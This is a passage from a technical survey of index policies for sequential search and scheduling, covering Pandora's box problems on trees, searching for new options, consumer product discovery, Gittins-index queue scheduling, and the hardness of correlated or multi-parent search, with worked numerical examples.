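with Φₙ₊₁(x) = x. The reservation value is the smallest x at which Φᵢ(x) = x. For B, the function is max{x, 6 + 0.5x} when x is at most 14, and the two expressions meet at 12. For A, it is max{x, 5 + 0.5x} when x is at most 12, and they meet at 10. A is therefore worth opening, but only after K:

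| Order, stopping at the first prize | Expected prize | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, A, B | 10.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| A, B, K | 10.5 | 2.75 | 7.75 |
| A, K, B | 10.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

Every order finds a prize with probability 3/4, so the orders differ only in cost. The last row is the worst because the searcher pays for A without continuing straight to B. Once A is open, the searcher should always continue to B, because B's value of 12 is higher than K's 11.

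### Runs of boxes that act as one

Boodaghians and colleagues call a run like A and B a macrobox. It starts with one box and continues for as long as the boxes that follow have higher reservation values than the first. A searcher who starts a macrobox either opens every box in it or finds a prize that ends the whole search. This is because the searcher starts it only when its first box has the highest reservation value available. Each later box in it has a higher reservation value than the first, so a prize good enough to make the searcher skip that box also makes every other available box not worth opening.

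As with the discounted index, the value of a macrobox's first box depends only on the boxes in that macrobox, not on lower-ranked descendants. Suppose that B unlocks another box, C, which costs 1 to open and holds 14 with probability 0.4. C's value is 11.5, which is above A's value of 10, so C joins the macrobox. Opening A, B and, if necessary, C has an expected cost of 2.5 and finds the 14 with probability 0.7, so A's value rises to 14 − 2.5/0.7 = 10.4. If C held the prize with probability 0.2 instead, its value would be 9, so it would start a new macrobox and A's value would stay at 10.

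The search inside a macrobox doesn't depend on the prize the searcher holds at the start, because the searcher starts only if that prize is below the first box's value and stops partway only for a prize above that value. The macrobox therefore has a single joint distribution of cost and prize, so it behaves like one box with a random cost.

### Turning a tree into a line

A tree adds the problem of choosing between branches. Boodaghians and colleagues solve it by turning each subtree into a line, starting with the leaves:

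1. Treat each box without children as a line of one box.
2. When all the children of a box have lines, merge these lines into one. At each step, compare the next box in each line and take the one with the highest value.
3. Calculate the parent's value as if it were followed by the merged line, and put the parent at the front.
4. Repeat until the root is at the front of a single line.

Suppose a licence, L, costs 1 and unlocks both K and A. The merged line is K, A, B. B has the highest value but comes last because it must follow A, which ranks below K. If we include only K, the licence has a value of 14 − 2.5/0.5 = 9. A's value is higher than 9, so we also include A and B, which raises the licence's value to 14 − 3.5/0.75 = 9.33.

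The theorem states that it is optimal to always open the available box with the highest generalised reservation value, and to stop when the best prize found exceeds the values of all available boxes. These values don't depend on what the searcher finds, so the searcher can write down the whole order before opening anything and use the results only to decide when to stop. Computing the values takes time polynomial in the number of boxes and the number of possible prizes. Ordinary dynamic programming would have to consider every set of boxes that might already be open, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially. The theorem requires each box to have only one parent, since even finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when boxes can have several.

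Fixing the stopping point in advance as well can greatly reduce the average payoff. Boodaghians and colleagues give a family of examples, one of which has many identical boxes that each cost 0.95 to open, hold 100 with probability 0.01, and have a reservation value of 5. With an unlimited supply, opening boxes until the prize turns up earns 5 on average, while deciding beforehand how many to open earns at most about 0.15.

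In practice, the searcher often has to estimate the prize distributions from samples. Boodaghians and colleagues show that if prizes and costs lie between 0 and 1, the number of samples per box needed to come within ε of the best possible result grows roughly as n/ε². Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data.

### The exchange argument

The swap from the previous section also shows why higher values go first here. Take two macroboxes, P and Q, each of which either yields a prize that ends the search or yields nothing. Let p and q be their chances of success. Because a reservation value is the expected net gain divided by the chance of success, the net gains are p·z_P and q·z_Q. Starting with P earns p·z_P + (1 − p)·q·z_Q, and starting with Q earns q·z_Q + (1 − q)·p·z_P. The difference is

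pq(z_P − z_Q),

which is positive if P has the higher value. The advantage of starting with P is the chance that both would have succeeded, multiplied by the gap between their values. For K and the line A, B, the difference is ½ × ½ × (11 − 10) = 0.25, as in the table.

The full proof uses induction on the number of closed boxes. Suppose the searcher starts with Q although P has a higher value. By induction, they should then finish the part of Q that ranks above P and turn to P. Boodaghians and colleagues compare this with a plan that explores P first, stops if it yields a prize at least as large as any value that would remain after both, and otherwise explores Q. If neither yields such a prize, both plans reach the same position. In the other cases, the advantage of starting with P is at least pq(z_P − z_Q) plus some nonnegative terms for smaller prizes, where p and q are now the chances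 of a prize above z_P.

This assumes that Q is worth opening. If the prize in hand exceeds Q's value, we can imagine a discount on Q's first box just large enough to make Q worth opening. The plan that starts with Q always receives the discount, whereas the plan that starts with P receives it only if it reaches Q. Starting with P is at least as good with the discount, so it is also at least as good without it.

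Another proof of Weitzman's rule, which Boodaghians and colleagues credit to Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, also gives the value of a search. Imagine an investor who pays to open a box in return for any part of the prize above z. By the definition of z, the investor breaks even on average as long as the searcher always takes a prize that exceeds z. The searcher then opens boxes for free, but each prize is capped at z. No policy can earn more than the expected value of the largest capped prize, and Weitzman's rule earns that amount. For alpha and omega, the expected value is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78.

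Boodaghians and colleagues thought this technique didn't extend to boxes with parents. Zhang later used capped values to prove that the index policy is optimal on trees where the prizes are at the ends of the branches. In the example, K is worth 11 with probability 1/2 and the line is worth 10 with probability 1/2, so the search is worth 5.5 + 2.5 = 8.0. Zhang applies the result to online shopping, where a buyer sees partial information about a product before clicking on it. Prices turn out to be lower if shops have to commit to them at the first stage, when the buyer can still easily go elsewhere.

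### Research projects that need one success

In Boodaghians and colleagues' model, opening a parent always unlocks its children, but in research a stage can fail and close off everything that depends on it. In *Index Policies for Stochastic Search in a Forest* (2004), Denardo, Rothblum and Van der Heyden model a project as a set of activities, each with a cost and a chance of success. A firm can attempt an activity only if all the activities leading to it have succeeded. The project pays off once the firm completes a path from a starting activity to a final one. The best policy is to attempt the activity with the highest index and give up when no remaining index is positive.

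The index is the ratio R/λ from Sethuraman and Tsitsiklis's model, the expected net gain divided by the chance of ending the process. Now suppose A is a feasibility study that succeeds with probability 0.8, and the firm can attempt B only if the study succeeds. Attempting A, and then B if possible, has an expected net gain of −1 + 0.8 × 6 = 3.8 and a 0.4 chance of completing the project. A's index is therefore 9.5 instead of 10.

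In the basic model, only a final activity can complete the project, and all earlier ones just cost money. Once an early activity succeeds, the firm has paid for it, so the best activity it unlocks has a higher index than the early activity had. The firm should therefore follow up each success before trying another path. Denardo and colleagues use this structure to compute all the indices in time that grows with the square of the number of activities.

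The search for the best prize fits the same framework. We can treat "take a prize of v" as an option that earns v and always ends the process, so its index is v. Opening a box unlocks this option along with the box's children. For K, the net gain is −1.5 + 7 = 5.5 and the chance of ending the process is 1/2, so the index is again 5.5 / (1/2) = 11. When there are finitely many possible prizes, the short proof from the previous section also applies to the tree-constrained search.

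### How this differs from the discounted problem

Boodaghians and colleagues write that the techniques for branching bandits can't handle their objective, whereas Zhang calls the search problem a special case of a branching bandit. Boodaghians and colleagues are right about Keller and Oldale's discounted model, in which rewards add up and taking one doesn't end the process, but Zhang is right if we allow options that end the process.

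Without discounting, delay doesn't reduce a prize's value, but the order still matters because an early success saves the cost of opening more boxes. The index is the net gain per unit of probability that the search ends, instead of the reward per unit of discounted time. The slope of Φ, which was the expected discount at retirement, is now the probability that the searcher ends up with the starting prize. For the line A, B, this probability is 1/2 when the starting prize is below 10.

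The two objectives can lead to opposite decisions. If alpha and omega made different products, the firm could collect both savings. With discounting and equal development times, it should start with alpha, because 62.5 is more than 28. If it can use only one, it should start with omega.

Finding a good prize adds a competing option to the frontier. This makes the other boxes less worth opening but doesn't change the boxes themselves, so the requirement that unpulled options stay frozen still holds.

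### Correlated prizes and shared costs

The order is fixed in advance only because the prizes are independent. *Markovian Pandora's box* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the prize in each box depend on the one in its parent. Each box then has a separate reservation value for each possible result in its parent, so the best order depends on what the searcher finds. Suppose A's contents are worthless but reveal whether B's chance of holding the prize is 0.8 or 0.2, which are equally likely. B's reservation value is then 12.75 or 9, and A's is 10.25. If K costs 2 instead of 1.5, its reservation value is 10. The searcher should open A first, then go to B if its chance is 0.8 and to K if B's chance is 0.2. The paper shows that an optimal policy can still be computed in polynomial time when the boxes form a forest.

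A fixed order can also be optimal when boxes share costs, but reservation values may no longer help find it. *Pandora's Problem with Combinatorial Cost* (Berger, Ezra and colleagues, 2023) proves that some fixed order is always optimal in searches without parents where opening an extra box never costs more, and may cost less, when more boxes are already open. For example, viewing a second flat in the same neighbourhood takes less travel. Suppose two boxes each hold 2 with probability 1/3, and opening one or both costs 1 in total. Each has a reservation value of −1/3, so Weitzman's rule opens neither, although opening both earns 0.11 on average. In general, even deciding whether any policy makes a profit can require checking the costs of more than polynomially many sets of boxes.

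## When new options are found by search or arrive during the work

In the tree of boxes, the searcher knew from the start which boxes existed and what would unlock them. Often people don't know this. A town that is unhappy with its road contractor can invite new bids, but it can't choose who will respond. An online shopper can scroll further down the page without knowing which products will appear. Looking for new options takes time that could be spent on the options already available. An index policy can handle this trade-off if we treat looking as another option, whose children are random.

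### Search as an option

Fershtman and Pavan (2025), in *Searching for "Arms"*, study this problem with discounted rewards. At each step, the decision maker either pulls an option on the frontier or searches. Each search has a cost and adds a random set of new options. The decision maker immediately sees each new option's category, which determines what later pulls are likely to reveal. For the town, a contractor's category might be its bid, while the quality of its work becomes clear only over repeated jobs.

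The result of a search can depend on what earlier searches cost and how many options of each category they found. The model therefore covers searchers who tire, who improve with practice, or who gradually learn that the market is small. But the result can't depend on anything the decision maker learned by pulling the options found. If one contractor's bad work were evidence that the next contractor would also be bad, pulling one option would change the value of searching, and the state of the search would no longer stay fixed while the decision maker did something else.

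Under these conditions, the children of a search always include search itself, in a new state that records the latest result. Fershtman and Pavan note that this makes their problem a special case of a branching bandit. They also give a new proof that the index policy is optimal and a recursive formula for the search index.

The index of a search is defined like any other parent's index, using a plan that can include working on the options found and searching again. Under the usual stopping rule in the recursive formula, the plan stops once the search and all the options it has found have indices no higher than the search's index at the start.

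Suppose that β = 0.9, and a search costs 1 and finds a prize of 10 with probability 1/2. The search takes one step and collecting the prize takes another. If only one search is possible, its index is

(−1 + 0.9 × ½ × 10) / (1 + 0.9 × ½) = 3.5/1.45 = 2.41.

Suppose that the decision maker can search as often as they like. After one search, and after collecting any prize, they are back where they started, with the same search available at the same index. The recursive formula stops at that point, so the index is still 2.41. To check this, let V be the value of searching forever. Then V = 3.5 + 0.855V, where 0.855 is the expected discount by the time of the next search. This gives V = 24.1, or 2.41 per step. Repeating the search doesn't raise the rate because each repetition earns at the same rate as the first.

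### When to go back to old options

Fershtman and Pavan call a search technology stationary if every search has the same chances of each outcome. They call it improving if later searches are always at least as good as earlier ones, whatever has happened so far, and deteriorating if later searches are never better.

If search is stationary or improving, a decision maker who searches never needs to return to an option that was already on the frontier. Those options had indices no higher than the search index when search was chosen. Their indices don't change while they wait, and the search index never falls below its earlier level. In the example, someone who could also take a steady income of 2 will search forever and never take it.

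If search deteriorates, the decision maker may return to options set aside earlier. Suppose the chance of finding the prize falls from 0.5 to 0.3 after the first search. The index of the second search is then (−1 + 2.7)/1.27 = 1.34. The decision maker searches once, because the first search's index of 2.41 exceeds the steady income's index of 2, then collects any prize and goes back to the steady income.

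The first search still has an index of 2.41 in this case, because including a second search worth only 1.34 would lower the ratio. We can therefore value each search as if it were the last when search is stationary or deteriorating. This simplifies the calculation, but it gives the wrong answer if search improves. Suppose the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after the first search and stays there. Later searches have an index of 3.60, and the first has an index of 3.43 because it makes them available. Someone who values one search at a time and has a steady income of 3 will never search and will earn 30, although searching from the start would earn 34.3.

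Search may also be neither improving nor deteriorating, because the searcher is learning how likely it is to succeed. Suppose that searches either always succeed or never do, with equal probability. The first search still has a 50% chance of finding the prize, but if it succeeds, all later searches will too. The index of the first search is 3.74.

The search index also determines how patient to be with existing options. Suppose that a contractor is equally likely to be good or bad, a good one does a satisfactory job half the time, and a bad one never does. A satisfactory job is worth 1 to the town, and we can ignore prices. One satisfactory job proves that a contractor is good, which gives them an index of 0.5 from then on. Until that happens, their index falls with every failure:

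| Unsatisfactory jobs so far | Contractor's index |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 |

If a search takes one step and always finds one new contractor, its index is 0.33, so the town should give each contractor two chances before looking for another. But if searches after the first succeed only half the time, their index is 0.28, so the first contractor gets three chances.

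In Fershtman and Pavan's version, the buyer doesn't know how many firms there are, and the firms' costs are private. They find that a buyer who maximises its own surplus instead of total welfare gives low-cost firms too many chances before searching again, and high-cost firms too few.

A better search technology doesn't always make searching more attractive. If unsuccessful searches in the first example turned up a consolation prize of 2 instead of nothing, the search index would stay at 2.41, because the new prize has a lower index than the search. To find what an improvement is worth, we can use Fershtman and Pavan's formula for the income per step that the index policy earns:

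∫ (1 − E[β^κ(v)]) dv, from v = 0 upwards,

where κ(v) is the time until every available index has fallen to v or below. This is the earlier integral over retirement rewards, expressed as income. The value of an improvement is the increase in this integral. (The paper prints the two terms of the difference in the opposite order, which would give improvements a negative value.) An analyst could estimate it from data on how long people with different outside incomes keep going before they leave, without knowing the details of what they find. In the example, raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 for good is worth 11.9 to someone with no other options, but only 6.0 to someone with a steady income of 3.

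### Why search has an index

Fershtman and Pavan describe search as a "meta" arm, because someone who searches must also decide how to use what they find. They warn that meta arms seldom have an index, and give an example with β = 0.9. One option pays 1,000 on the first pull, which also reveals whether every later pull will pay 1 or 10, with equal probability. A second option pays either 100 once or 11 at every step, and the decision maker must choose irrevocably between these when first pulling it.

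The first pull should go to the option that pays 1,000. If that option then keeps paying 10, the best plan is to take the 100 from the second option and return to the first, which is worth 100 + 90 = 190, compared with 110 for taking 11 forever. If the first option keeps paying 1 instead, the same plan is worth only 100 + 9 = 109, so taking 11 forever is better. The best way to use the second option therefore depends on how the first one turned out and can't be calculated from the second option alone.

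Search avoids this problem because using one of the options it finds doesn't remove the others. A decision maker who finds two contractors and hires the better one can still hire the other later. So the order of work doesn't depend on what else is available, as in any subtree of a branching bandit.

Some searches end with an irrevocable choice, such as buying a house. In a supplement, Fershtman and Pavan show that the index policy remains optimal if, once it is possible to commit to an option, further work on it never reduces the value of committing, except where committing would be worth no more than the outside option anyway. To prove this, they suppose that every pull adds a separate, permanent option to commit at the current value. The newest is always the best, so keeping the old ones available changes nothing.

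### Discovering products and inspecting them

In *Optimal Search and Discovery*, Greminger (2021) applies the same idea to shopping, where the consumer buys at most one product and there is no discounting. A consumer who discovers a product sees some of its features, as in a list of search results. Inspecting the product, for instance by opening its page, reveals the rest at a further cost. The consumer can buy a product only after inspecting it.

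Each action has a reservation value. For buying, this is the product's worth. For inspecting, it is the reservation value from Weitzman's rule, given the features already visible. For discovering, it is the prize in hand that would leave the consumer indifferent between stopping and making one more discovery, then inspecting the products found in the best way. Greminger proves that always taking the action with the highest reservation value is optimal. The proof uses Keller and Oldale's theorem to show that an index policy is optimal, and shows that the index for discovery reduces to the form above if the prospects for further discoveries never improve.

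Suppose that discovering a phone costs 1 and inspecting it costs 1. Half of all phones look promising. Each of these suits the consumer with probability 1/2, and each of the others with probability 0.1. A suitable phone is worth 14 and an unsuitable one is worth nothing. A discovery is worth making if the consumer has less than 8 in hand, because at 8 the expected gain after inspection costs is ½ × (½ × (14 − 8) − 1) = 1, which equals the cost of discovery.

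| Action | Reservation value |
|---|---|
| Buy a suitable phone | 14 |
| Inspect a promising phone | 12 |
| Discover another phone | 8 |
| Inspect an unpromising phone | 4 |

The consumer inspects each promising phone as soon as it appears and skips the others. They come back to the skipped phones only if there is nothing left to discover. But if only one phone in five looked promising further down the list, the value of discovering would fall to 2.9 and the consumer would go back to the skipped phones before discovering more.

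Fershtman and Pavan (2026), in *Non-Sequential-Non-Cascading Clicking in Online Consumer Search*, use this to explain how people click on advertisements. In the data they cite, about half of searchers don't click on ads in the order displayed, and over half of those who click more than once go back up the list. If the consumer has to read each ad first and expects the ads to get worse further down the list, an ad that wasn't worth a click at first can become the best remaining choice. This behavior isn't explained by an ordinary Weitzman search, in which the consumer already knows about every product and an ad's position therefore plays no role.

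Greminger also extends the capped prizes from the proof of Weitzman's rule to predict what the consumer will buy without following every possible sequence of actions. A product's capped value is now the smallest of its worth, its inspection value and the value of discovering. The consumer buys the product with the highest capped value. If several products tie at the value of discovering, the consumer buys the one discovered first. As before, the expected value of the highest capped value equals the value of the whole search. With an endless supply of phones, this is 8. With only one phone to discover, it is ¼ × 8 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.2.

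Improvements to a shop can be compared by how much they raise the value of the search. With an endless supply of phones, cutting the cost of discovery by 0.1 raises that value from 8 to 8.4, while cutting the cost of inspection by the same amount raises it only to 8.2, because the consumer inspects only half of the phones. Greminger proves that if products appear one at a time and there are enough of them, reducing the discovery cost always helps more than reducing the inspection cost by the same amount.

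If consumers learn about the market as they discover products, an index policy is still optimal, but an index that looks only one discovery ahead may undervalue discovery. Consumers who find many promising phones on a list expect more from the rest of it, even if none of those phones turns out to be suitable. Greminger suggests bounding the true value from below by allowing for only a fixed number of further discoveries, and from above by assuming that the next discovery will settle all uncertainty about the market. In the earlier example where searches either always succeed or never do, the lower bound is 2.41 allowing for one search and 3.04 allowing for two. The upper bound is exact there because the first search settles all uncertainty.

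### Problems of unknown difficulty

The rule about never returning to old options fails if pulling an option reveals something about the others. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) studies someone who is trying to solve a problem and can pay to think of a new approach at any time. Each approach is either valid or flawed. Working on a valid approach eventually produces a solution, at a rate that depends on the problem's difficulty, while working on a flawed one never does.

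If the solver knows how difficult the problem is, then the approaches are independent and thinking of a new one is a stationary search. Wu proves that the solver should work on each approach for the same fixed time, then abandon it for good and think of another. This time is longer if new approaches take more effort to think of, and shorter if valid approaches give results faster.

If the difficulty is unknown, a failure could mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and half of all approaches are valid. A day's work on a valid approach always solves an easy problem but solves a hard one only 10% of the time. After one failed day on the first approach, the chance that it is valid is 31%. A failed day on a second approach raises the chance that the first is valid to 37%, because the problem now looks more likely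 to be hard. It also lowers the chance that a new approach would succeed on its first day from about 20% to 15%. The first approach has become more attractive relative to a new one, even though nobody has worked on it since its own failure.

The usual index doesn't apply when options change while nobody is working on them. Wu instead finds the optimal policy by comparing different orders of work. Under this policy, the solver always works on the approaches that have had the least effort, splitting time equally between them, and thinks of a new one when all the approaches have reached a threshold that rises with their number. The solver therefore works on a new approach alone until it catches up with the others, then works on all of them together before looking for another.

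Wu also finds that the solver never stops looking for new approaches if hard problems are solvable at all, even if they would not have started had they known the problem was hard. After long enough without success, the most likely explanation is that all the approaches so far were flawed. Failing with a flawed approach gives no information about the problem's difficulty, so the solver becomes almost as hopeful about a new approach as at the start. If hard problems are impossible, the solver stops looking after a finite number of approaches.

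### Jobs that arrive during the work

New options can also appear without a search. While a mechanic repairs one machine, customers may bring in others. In the simplest model, jobs arrive in a Poisson stream, which means the average rate is constant and the chance of an arrival in the next minute is the same whatever has happened before.

We can count the jobs that arrive during a pull as its children, as in Whittle's problem with continually appearing projects. If a machine arrives every two hours on average, a one-hour repair has an average of 0.5 children and a three-hour repair has 1.5. The repair doesn't cause the arrivals, but the model only requires that the distribution of children depend only on the type of option pulled. It does here, because the number of arrivals depends only on how long the pull lasts. When no jobs are waiting, we can treat waiting for the next one as another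 option. It lasts until a job arrives, and its children are that job and itself.

Klimov's queueing problem adds a second source of children. As *Optimal Scheduling and Exact Response Time Analysis for Multistage Jobs* (2018) describes it, one server handles jobs of several classes and can't interrupt a job once it has started. A finished job of class i immediately returns as a job of class j with probability pᵢⱼ, and otherwise leaves. For example, diagnosing a fault may lead to a repair. Each job costs a certain amount per hour until it leaves, and the aim is to minimise the long-run average cost per hour.

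If no jobs return, the best policy is the cμ rule, which does the job with the highest cμ first, where c is the cost per hour of waiting and μ is the completion rate, or 1 divided by the average duration. Suppose job A costs 3 an hour and takes half an hour, and job B costs 5 an hour and takes an hour. Job A has a cμ of 3 × 2 = 6 and job B has 5 × 1 = 5, so job A should go first. The total cost is then 1.5 + 7.5 = 9, compared with 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 in the other order.

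This ranking doesn't depend on how often new jobs arrive. To see why, we can use the earlier equation for the expected length of a long pull without discounting. If jobs of type j arrive at rate λⱼ, a pull of type i has λⱼE[Vᵢ] children of type j on average, so

E[Tᵢ] = E[Vᵢ] · (1 + Σⱼ λⱼE[Tⱼ]),

where the sum runs over the types that rank higher. The factor in brackets is the same for every i. Arrivals therefore make all long pulls longer in the same proportion, which leaves their order unchanged.

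If jobs can return, a job's index is the fastest rate at which the server can reduce the job's waiting cost per hour. In *The Gittins Policy in the M/G/1 Queue*, Scully and Harchol-Balter (2021) define this rate as the expected fall in that hourly cost divided by the expected time spent working, where the server chooses when to stop to maximize this ratio.

Suppose that a broken machine costs 4 an hour. Diagnosis takes one hour and fixes the fault with probability 0.75. Otherwise, the machine needs a four-hour repair. Diagnosis alone reduces the cost by 3 an hour on average and takes an hour, so its index is 3. Continuing until the machine works would reduce the cost by 4 but take 2 hours on average, which gives only 2. The repair has an index of 4/4 = 1. If another job costs 5 an hour and takes two hours, its index is 2.5, so it should come between the diagnosis and the repair:

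| Order of work | Expected cost of the machine | Expected cost of the other job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, other job, repair if needed | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Other job, diagnosis, repair if needed | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Diagnosis, repair if needed, other job | 8 | 20 | 28 |

### Why arrivals must be memoryless

Suppose two jobs are waiting and the server can't interrupt a job once it starts. Job A takes four hours and costs 5 an hour until it is finished, so its index is 1.25. Job B takes one hour and costs 1 an hour, so its index is 1. An urgent one-hour job that costs 10 an hour will arrive in exactly one hour. If the server follows the indices, it starts with A, the urgent job waits three hours, and the total cost is 66. If it starts with B, it is free when the urgent job arrives, and the total cost is 41.

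With Poisson arrivals, nobody can plan around an urgent job in this way. It is equally likely to arrive during any hour of work, and both A and B must be done eventually, so their order doesn't change the average wait for urgent jobs.

Non-Poisson arrivals break the branching model's rule that children depend only on the type of the option pulled. If a job arrives every hour on the hour, the number that arrive during a half-hour repair depends on when the repair starts. To restore the rule, we would have to include the time since the last arrival in every waiting job's type. That time changes whatever the server does, so waiting jobs would no longer be frozen. The same problem arises if the arrival rate varies during the day, as at rush hour.

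Scully and Terenin mention two exceptions. Jobs can arrive in batches if the batches are independent of each other and arrive in a Poisson stream. The jobs within a batch can be related, just as the children of one pull can be. And if all work takes a whole number of time steps, the new jobs need only be an independent random set at each step.

### The shortest average delay

If every job costs 1 an hour, the total cost per hour is the number of jobs in the system. Over the long run, the average number of jobs is the arrival rate times the average delay, which is the time from a job's arrival to its completion. A policy that minimises the average cost therefore also minimises the average delay.

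Scully and Harchol-Balter prove that the Gittins index policy does this in the M/G/1 queue, which has a single server, Poisson arrivals and any distribution of job lengths. Their theorem also allows waiting costs that differ between jobs and change as work proceeds, jobs that the server can interrupt only at certain points, and arrivals in batches. It requires that, on average, jobs arrive more slowly than the server can complete them, and that interrupting a job carries no penalty and loses no work.

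If the server knows how long each job will take, a job's index is 1 divided by its remaining time, so the policy always works on the job closest to completion. If the length is unknown, the index is the highest ratio, over all possible deadlines, of the chance of finishing by the deadline to the expected time spent up to it. The earlier repair, which takes either one day or ten with equal probability, starts with an index of ½ ÷ 1 = 0.5, based on trying it for one day. After an unsuccessful day, its index drops to 1/9. A job known to take three days has an index of 1/3, so the mechanic should try the repair for one day, then do the three-day job, and then finish the repair if necessary. The two delays add up to 11 days on average, compared with 11.5 if the three-day job goes first and 14 if the mechanic always finishes the repair first.

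People had cited this optimality result for decades before anyone proved it in full. In 1973 Nash showed that a version of the bandit problem turns into queue scheduling as the discount factor approaches 1. But taking this limit rigorously requires extra conditions, and Gittins's proof needed finitely many classes of jobs and a fixed upper limit on job length. Scully and Harchol-Balter reviewed eleven earlier proofs and found that each either restricted the jobs or costs, or compared the policy only with other index policies.

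Their own proof works with the queue directly. For any cut-off r, they measure the work that would be needed to bring every job either to completion or to a point where its index is at most 1/r. Call this W(r). Apart from any stretch of work that the server can't interrupt, the index policy always does this work before anything else, so it keeps the average of W(r) as low as possible for every r at once. If the server can interrupt jobs at any time, the average waiting cost per hour is

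∫ E[W(r)]/r² dr, from r = 0 upwards,

so the index policy minimises that too. For example, a job with x hours left and a cost of 1 an hour has an index of 1/x. It adds x to W(r) when r is greater than x and nothing otherwise. The integral of x/r² from x upwards is 1, which is the job's cost per hour. Work that the server can't interrupt adds a further cost, but this is the same under every policy.

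The theorem holds exactly only for one server, but *An analysis of Klimov's problem with parallel servers* (Glazebrook, 2003) shows that Klimov's rule is close to optimal with several servers when they are very busy.

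## When options share a parent's role or share information

The Gittins index of an option depends only on that option and its descendants, so it leaves out any value that two options have only in combination. The index policy can therefore pass up a profitable project altogether when a task has two prerequisites, or when working on one option reveals something about another that is already available.

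### Joint prerequisites and shared tests

Let β = 0.9, and suppose that pulling A or B gives a reward of −1. Pulling both unlocks a prize of 10. Neither unlocks anything alone, so each has an index of −1, and a decision maker who follows the indices and is free to do nothing will do nothing. But pulling A, then B, then collecting the prize earns −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2.

The frozen condition fails here. Once A is done, doing B is enough to unlock the prize, so B's index rises from −1 to (−1 + 9)/1.9 = 4.21 even though nobody has worked on B.

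This case is easy to repair. A and B can't fail and are useless separately, so their order doesn't matter, and we can make B a child of A and the prize a child of B. A's index then becomes 6.2/2.71 = 2.29, and the index policy works again. The end of this section covers the harder case where A and B can fail.

Now suppose instead that A is a test that costs 1 and reveals whether B, which is available from the start, pays 4 or −6. The two payoffs are equally likely, so B pays −1 on average and both indices are again −1. Testing first, and pulling B only after a good result, earns −1 + 0.9 × ½ × 4 = 0.8 on average. The same thing can happen without a separate test. If two neighbouring drilling sites are equally likely to both pay 4 or both pay −6, drilling the first reveals what the second pays, and the expected earnings are again 0.8.

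If B became available only after the test, the result would be part of B's type, as in the oil survey example. A's index would be 0.8/1.45 = 0.55, and the index policy would run the test. Information that passes only from parent to child changes no waiting option, so it does not undermine the index policy. We could use this model for the original problem too, since pulling B untested is never worthwhile there. But if it were sometimes worthwhile, the model would remove a choice that the decision maker has.

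With many correlated options, the loss can be much larger. Most research on this concerns a version of Weitzman's boxes in which each box holds a price, and the searcher wants to minimise the price paid plus the cost of opening boxes. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the searcher knows the correlations only through a sample of past cases. It proves that no efficient method can guarantee a cost within a fixed multiple of the best strategy's, or even within a multiple that grows more slowly than the number of boxes.

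For example, suppose one of 100 boxes holds a bargain, and a serial number in another box determines which one. Someone who knows how to decode the number opens only two boxes, while someone who has seen only past cases, each with a different serial number, may have to open about 50.

Researchers therefore use an easier benchmark, which *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) calls partially adaptive. It is the best strategy that fixes the order of boxes in advance and uses the results only to decide when to stop. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, show that Weitzman's rule can be extended to correlated boxes with a cost within a constant factor of this benchmark. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) reduces that factor to 4, the best that an efficient method can achieve unless P = NP. A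 searcher's cost may therefore be up to four times that of the best fixed-order strategy, which may also be far from optimal.

### Several routes to the same box

Even when prizes are independent, an index policy may not be optimal if a box can have several parents. Boodaghians and colleagues, whose theorem for trees appeared earlier, also study acyclic graphs, where a box can have several parents but no path leads from a box back to itself. The searcher needs to open only one of a box's parents before opening the box.

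In the following example, as before, the searcher keeps only the best prize and there is no discounting:

- A is free and holds 10 with probability 1/2.
- B costs 3 and always holds 8.
- C costs 2 and is empty.
- D is free and holds 24 with probability 1/2, but the searcher can open it only after B or C.

The searcher should open A first, since it costs nothing. What to do next depends on the result:

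| Result of A | B, then D | C, then D (then B if still empty-handed) |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 13 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 14 | 15 |

If A is empty, B is worth its higher cost because its prize of 8 is a fallback if D is also empty. If A holds 10, the searcher has no use for an 8 and needs only the cheapest way to reach D. No fixed ranking of B and C is right in both cases. The best policy earns 14 on average, while the best fixed order earns 13.75.

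Boodaghians and colleagues prove with a similar four-box example that the best order can depend on what the searcher finds. They also prove that finding a strategy within a factor of 0.9997 of optimal is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network where each point has three links. Even getting within about 0.12% of the smallest size is NP-hard.

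This becomes a search problem if each point is an empty box that costs 1 to open and each link is a free box that holds a large prize with a small probability. The searcher can open a link's box after opening the point at either end. Because only points cost anything, the best search reaches new links through as few points as possible. A search close enough to optimal would therefore reveal a set of points close enough to the smallest. This construction needs only two levels of boxes, so the problem is hard even without long chains of prerequisites.

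The problem is just as hard on a tree if a matroid constraint, such as "at most one box from each group", limits which sets of boxes the searcher may open. To show this, we can put a separate copy of each link box under each of its parents and allow the searcher to open only one copy. This gives every box a single parent without changing the problem.

### Measuring how close a strategy comes

The factor of 0.9997 doesn't compare net earnings. Boodaghians and colleagues call a strategy C-approximate if, for every other strategy,

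its expected prize − its expected cost ≥ C × (the other's expected prize) − (the other's expected cost).

The approximation factor applies only to the prize. Suppose the best strategy finds a prize of 100 on average at a cost of 60, so it earns 40. A 0.9-approximate strategy earns at least 90 − 60 = 30.

This definition is useful because a ratio of net earnings can be misleading. Suppose every strategy must first open an empty box that costs 35. The best strategy, which used to earn 40, now earns 5, and one that used to earn 30 now loses 5. The second strategy has gone from three quarters of the optimum to a loss, although its other choices are the same. The hardness result also holds for the ordinary ratio, because any strategy that earns a share C of the best net earnings is C-approximate.

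Boodaghians and colleagues show that, under this definition, for any adaptive strategy there is a fixed set of boxes such that opening all of them, regardless of what they contain, earns at least half the adaptive strategy's expected prize minus its full expected cost. This holds for acyclic graphs and for much more general restrictions on the order of opening, as long as the prizes are independent.

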